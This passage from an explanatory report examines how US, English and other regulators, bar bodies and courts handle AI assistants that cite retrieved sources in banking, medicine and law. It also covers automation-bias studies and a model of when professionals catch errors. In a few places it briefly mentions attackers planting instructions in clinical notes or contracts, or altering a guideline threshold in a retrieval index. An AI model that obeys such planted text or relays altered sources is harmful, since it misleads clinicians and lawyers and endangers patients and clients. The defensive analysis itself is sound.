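The answer log and the inventory are most useful together. Suppose an auditor asks why the bank made an £18,000 payment on one signature on 3 July 2025. The log shows that the employee asked the assistant for the single-signature limit that morning and that it answered £25,000, based on version 4 of the policy. The inventory shows that the bank did not index version 5 until 9 July, eight days after it took effect.

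The bank can then look for other cases. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC flags false statements about fees, rates, account status and policies. It also suggests that after an AI error a bank may identify everyone affected. The bank would list every answer about the limit from 1 to 8 July, then every payment between £10,000 and £25,000 sent with one signature on those dates. Without the log, it would have to review all such payments and could not tell which employees had relied on the assistant.

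## What health and legal authorities have asked for

Doctors and lawyers are personally responsible for their work, and the authorities that oversee them rely on this when dealing with AI. US law exempts some medical software from device regulation if a clinician can review the basis for its advice. Courts hold lawyers responsible for every case they cite, no matter which tool found it. Both approaches assume that the professional will open the source and that their copy is reliable.

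### Where the FDA draws the line

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. A 2016 statute exempts some software that advises health professionals, and the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from sensors and laboratory tests.
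2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records, published studies or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Unlike the statute, the guidance is not binding. Systems that use an X-ray as the search query, like those in the M3Att experiments, fail the first criterion and remain devices. Software that gives treatment advice directly to patients also remains a device, because it fails the third.

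The fourth criterion matters most for a hospital assistant that cites retrieved passages. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the FDA recommends identifying the sources and making them available to the user, with a date or version for a clinical guideline. It also recommends that the software explain how the source applies to the particular patient and point out missing information.

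Two FDA examples show how much this requires. A program that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies qualifies for the exemption because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and shows which ones best match the patient. The FDA considers a similar program that ranks depression treatments a device because the user cannot get the full reports or see which studies best match the patient.

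A hospital assistant that displays only a 1,000-character passage would therefore probably fall short of what the FDA asks for. It would do better to link to the whole guideline, give its version and explain why it applies to this patient. A citation to a journal article might also be inadequate if the hospital does not subscribe to the journal, though the FDA does not discuss that case.

The second criterion comes closest to covering the corpus. The FDA takes "general medical information" to mean material that someone has independently verified as accurate, reliable and complete on important points. Published guidelines would usually qualify, but a collection of articles copied from hospital websites, like the one behind the Turkish diabetes assistant, might not.

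Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the sources. The FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion, which grows under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical, and criticises it for not addressing AI.

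Under the exemption, a developer who shows the sources clearly can keep the product outside device regulation, which leaves clinicians to do much of the checking a regulator might have done. If someone changes a kidney-function threshold in the hospital's stored copy of a dosing guideline from 30 to 15, the assistant can still display the correct title and version along with the full text. It would then appear to meet the fourth criterion, even though every clinician who follows the link would read the wrong threshold.

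Regulating a retrieval system as a medical device would only partly help protect the data it retrieves. Makers of internet-connected devices must generally give the FDA a software bill of materials when they apply to sell a device, but that inventory need not list the guidelines in the system's index.

### A disclosure rule on its way out

A second US rule deals with sources directly. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need a certified system to take part in some Medicare payment programmes. In 2024, 99% of hospitals reported having one.

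ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) lists what certified systems must disclose about the decision tools they contain. For tools based on published evidence, users must be able to see a citation of the research or guideline, who developed the tool, who funded it, and when the tool or its source was released and revised. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) shows that the citation and dates were already required. A 2024 rule expanded the list and added a longer one for predictive tools, covering their training data, testing and known limitations.

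A revision date would help a clinician notice an outdated guideline, but the rule fits retrieval poorly. An assistant built on a language model would probably count as a predictive tool, and the list of disclosures for those tools covers training data but not the citation or revision date of a reference document. The disclosures also describe a tool as a whole, while an assistant may draw on thousands of documents.

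Developers had to supply descriptions only for tools they provided as part of their own product. Each hospital decided which staff could see the descriptions, and ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to make sure their organisation gave them access.

ONC's HTI-5 rule, published in October 2026, removes these source disclosure requirements for both kinds of tool from 28 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The rule also removes the duty to analyse and reduce the risks of predictive tools. The old requirements still apply until 28 December.

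ONC relied partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). These reports are plausible, since Ding and colleagues also found that readers seldom check citations. But a hospital's pharmacist or safety team could use a revision date on behalf of hundreds of clinicians who never look at it.

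The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support requirements unchanged, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026). The California Attorney General (2026) compared the disclosures for predictive tools to a nutrition label. Other hospitals and clinicians objected that the proposed change would leave them to vet AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC replied that it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

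Certified systems must still let clinicians record feedback on evidence-based tools. The 2024 text specifies that the record includes the advice, the action taken, the user and the date. If three doctors reported the same odd threshold, the hospital would have a reason to compare its guideline with the issuer's copy. Hospitals can also use their contracts to require the disclosures that were lost.

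### Hospital guidance and patient data

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published voluntary guidance titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. It covers seven subjects, from governance to staff training. The advice most relevant to a retrieval corpus is on monitoring, and it recommends that hospitals compare outputs with known values, check AI tools more often when they influence clinical decisions, and ensure that the tools rely on up-to-date data.

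"Up-to-date data" could include guidelines, but the two organisations do not mention retrieved documents. They advise hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and to agree on how vendors will report updates. They also suggest a contractual right to audit how vendors handle the hospital's data. A hospital would have to negotiate a separate right to inspect a vendor's own library of medical articles.

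The Joint Commission has since launched a certification based on this work. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, announced in July 2026 that it was the first health system to earn it (*HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI*). The programme assesses the organisation and does not certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certified hospital could therefore still use an assistant whose sources no one outside the vendor has examined. CHAI's accompanying playbooks do cover vendor oversight, as the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes.

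The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, legally requires hospitals and their contractors to protect electronic patient data from improper alteration. This covers clinical notes in the corpus, including any in which someone has hidden an instruction. A dosing guideline contains no patient data, so this duty does not directly apply to it, although a wrong threshold could harm far more patients than one altered note.

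In January 2025 the US health department proposed a stronger security rule that would require technology inventories and, at least once a year, written verification that contractors have certain safeguards in place. The department now expects to take final action in July 2027, according to Mondaq's *Final Action On HIPAA Security Rule Modifications Now Projected For July 2027*. The department's November 2026 changes to the privacy rule did not alter the security rule, according to National Law Review's *United States Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy* (2026).

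England's health service asks more of suppliers. Two clinical safety standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy health software, require each side to keep a hazard log and appoint a clinician responsible for safety. The 2018 versions were not written with retrieval in mind, but an assistant citing a superseded guideline is the kind of hazard that belongs in such a log, and the manufacturer would have to record what it does to prevent it.

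### What bar associations ask of lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA) published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. It interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct and is not binding in itself, because each state adopts and enforces its own rules.

As part of the duty of competence, the ABA expects lawyers to reasonably understand what their AI tool can and cannot do. They may not rely on its output without an appropriate degree of independent verification, which depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts need not reread them all if the tool's summaries were accurate when tested on a smaller set. In court proceedings, lawyers must check the tool's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to cite controlling authority.

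The sampling in the contract example is reasonable for random mistakes but unsafe against an attacker. Suppose a lawyer checks 50 of 1,000 contracts and finds no errors. If the tool misread 10% of contracts at random, the chance of finding none would be only about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰), so the result would be reassuring. But if the other side had planted an instruction in a single contract, the sample would miss it 95% of the time.

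The ABA also accepts that a tool designed for legal work may need less verification, particularly if the lawyer has had good experience with it. The Stanford audit is a reason for caution, because specialist tools also made errors on its difficult questions. Good experience is also a weak guide if the lawyer missed the tool's errors.

Opinion 512 covers the choice of a tool as well as the final check. It says lawyers should investigate a tool's reliability and security, find out whether it keeps client information and consider that attackers may target its servers. These duties mainly protect client confidences. They could also lead a lawyer to ask how quickly a vendor marks overruled cases, but the ABA does not require lawyers to ask this.

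State bodies in Texas and Oregon issued opinions in early 2025 that likewise leave the lawyer responsible for verifying what the tool produces.

### Courts and false citations

US courts have mostly applied rules that predate AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, based on a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments have support. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented and then standing by them. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on to confirm that they exist and are valid.

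The leading English judgment is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, 18 of 45 cited cases did not exist, and a solicitor had relied on the client's research. The High Court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It held that lawyers must check research done with AI against authoritative sources before using it, whether they or others did the research. It warned that penalties range from public criticism to proceedings for contempt of court.

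The court also requires heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to ensure that everyone understands these obligations, and at future hearings it will ask whether they did. They could meet this requirement with training or a system that automatically checks every citation.

The court's examples of authoritative sources are the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official law reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers. An AI tool may have drawn its answer from one of those same publishers' databases.

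Some courts have written specific rules, which differ in how independent the check must be:

- In 2023 a federal judge in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify that a person had checked any AI-drafted text against printed reports or traditional legal databases. A federal appeals court covering Texas later considered a similar rule for its own cases and decided against it.
- Ontario requires a signed statement that the lawyer is satisfied that every authority in a written argument is authentic. The rule presumes that a case is authentic if a court, a government website or a commercial publisher has published it, unless there is evidence to the contrary.
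- The Supreme Court of New South Wales requires authors who used generative AI in written submissions to verify that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. They may not do this solely with another generative AI tool.

The New South Wales rule is the most demanding of the three because it requires lawyers to check that citations are relevant and accurate, not only that they exist. But a lawyer who checks the cited case in the vendor's database without using AI would comply even if the database's copy were wrong.

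### How far the rules reach

| Source of the duty | Level | What it asks | Reach beyond the professional's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Voluntary guidance on a binding statute | Let the clinician review identified, dated sources | Expects verified medical information, but exempt tools get no device review |
| ONC disclosures | Binding on certified developers until 28 December 2026 | Show citations and revision dates for evidence-based tools | Covers the developer's own tools |
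| Joint Commission and CHAI | Voluntary guidance | Monitor tools and keep their data up to date | Questions to vendors about testing |
| HIPAA security rule | Binding law | Protect patient data from alteration | Covers contractors, but not guidelines |
| English clinical safety standards | Required by the health service | Record and reduce hazards | Covers manufacturers |
| ABA Opinion 512 | Advisory | Verify according to the tool and the task | Investigate the tool's reliability and security |
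| *Ayinde* | Binding judgment | Check against authoritative sources | Covers managers, but not vendors |
| Ontario rule | Binding court rule | Certify that authorities are authentic | Presumes that a publisher's copy is authentic |

None of these legal rules directly requires a vendor to show that its database is complete, current and unaltered. A lawyer who relies on a false passage faces the penalty, while the vendor's liability depends largely on its contract. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to check citations, and vendors have less reason to record each document's history, although a vendor with a damaged reputation would also lose customers.

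### How often professionals catch errors

Lawyers and courts have missed many invented cases, even though these are easy to catch by searching for them. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a California filing had errors in about 9 of its 27 citations, and at least two of the cases did not exist. One lawyer had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to prepare an outline, and colleagues wrote the brief from it without knowing that AI had been used. The retired judge handling the dispute found the arguments persuasive at first and discovered the problem only after looking up the cases.

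Opponents do not reliably notice such errors either. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were false. It refused to award the other side any money, partly because that side had not reported the false citations to the court. Also in 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings with errors that came from their staff's use of AI.

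These are known failures, so they do not show how often checking works. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this more directly by giving 27 radiologists breast X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group got 20% right, the middle group 25% and the most experienced 46%. They could see the genuine image throughout, so access to the original evidence did not prevent most of the errors.

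Written advice can have a similar effect. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six patient cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of them, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73% on average and the other group 85%, although all had taken a 20-hour AI course and could use ordinary reference sources. The experiment was small, but it suggests that training and access to references are not enough on their own to protect physicians from wrong advice.

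Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, review randomised trials in which access to GPT-4 did not automatically improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, though treatment decisions were better in one trial. They conclude that a clinician and a model together can do worse than the model alone. For systems that retrieve documents, they recommend testing whether the sources are current and whether the citations represent them accurately.

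None of these experiments altered the source that the professional would check against. The study by Chanda and colleagues comes closer because its assistant cited sources, but those sources were genuine. Legal research offers even less evidence, since the court cases include only errors that someone eventually found.

### Checking against a separate copy

For a false passage that the professional does not recognise from memory, the check succeeds only if three things happen:

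P(caught) = P(opens the source) × P(the copy is separate from the corrupted one) × P(notices the difference)

Where the assistant's link leads can matter more than the reader's diligence. In an invented example, clinicians open the cited guideline half of the time, a quarter of those who open it look at the issuer's own website instead of the hospital's copy, and 80% of those notice the altered threshold. Clinicians then catch 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 10% of the errors. If the link always led to the issuer's website, they would catch 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 40%. If training instead persuaded every clinician to open the source but the link stayed the same, they would catch only 20%.

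The same change would help lawyers. An assistant could link each judgment to the court's own website, or a program could compare the vendor's text with the official one and flag any difference, such as a missing "not" that a tired reader might overlook. The comparison would not reveal that a later court had overruled the case. For that, the lawyer needs a citator, a service that lists how later cases have treated a decision. The Stanford audit showed that a citator's status symbols can mislead.

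A hospital's own sepsis protocol, like the bank's payments policy, has no outside publisher to provide a separate copy. The clinician could check the assistant's text only against the version that the protocol's owner approved, so the hospital has to keep that version, or at least its hash, where the people who edit the index cannot change it.
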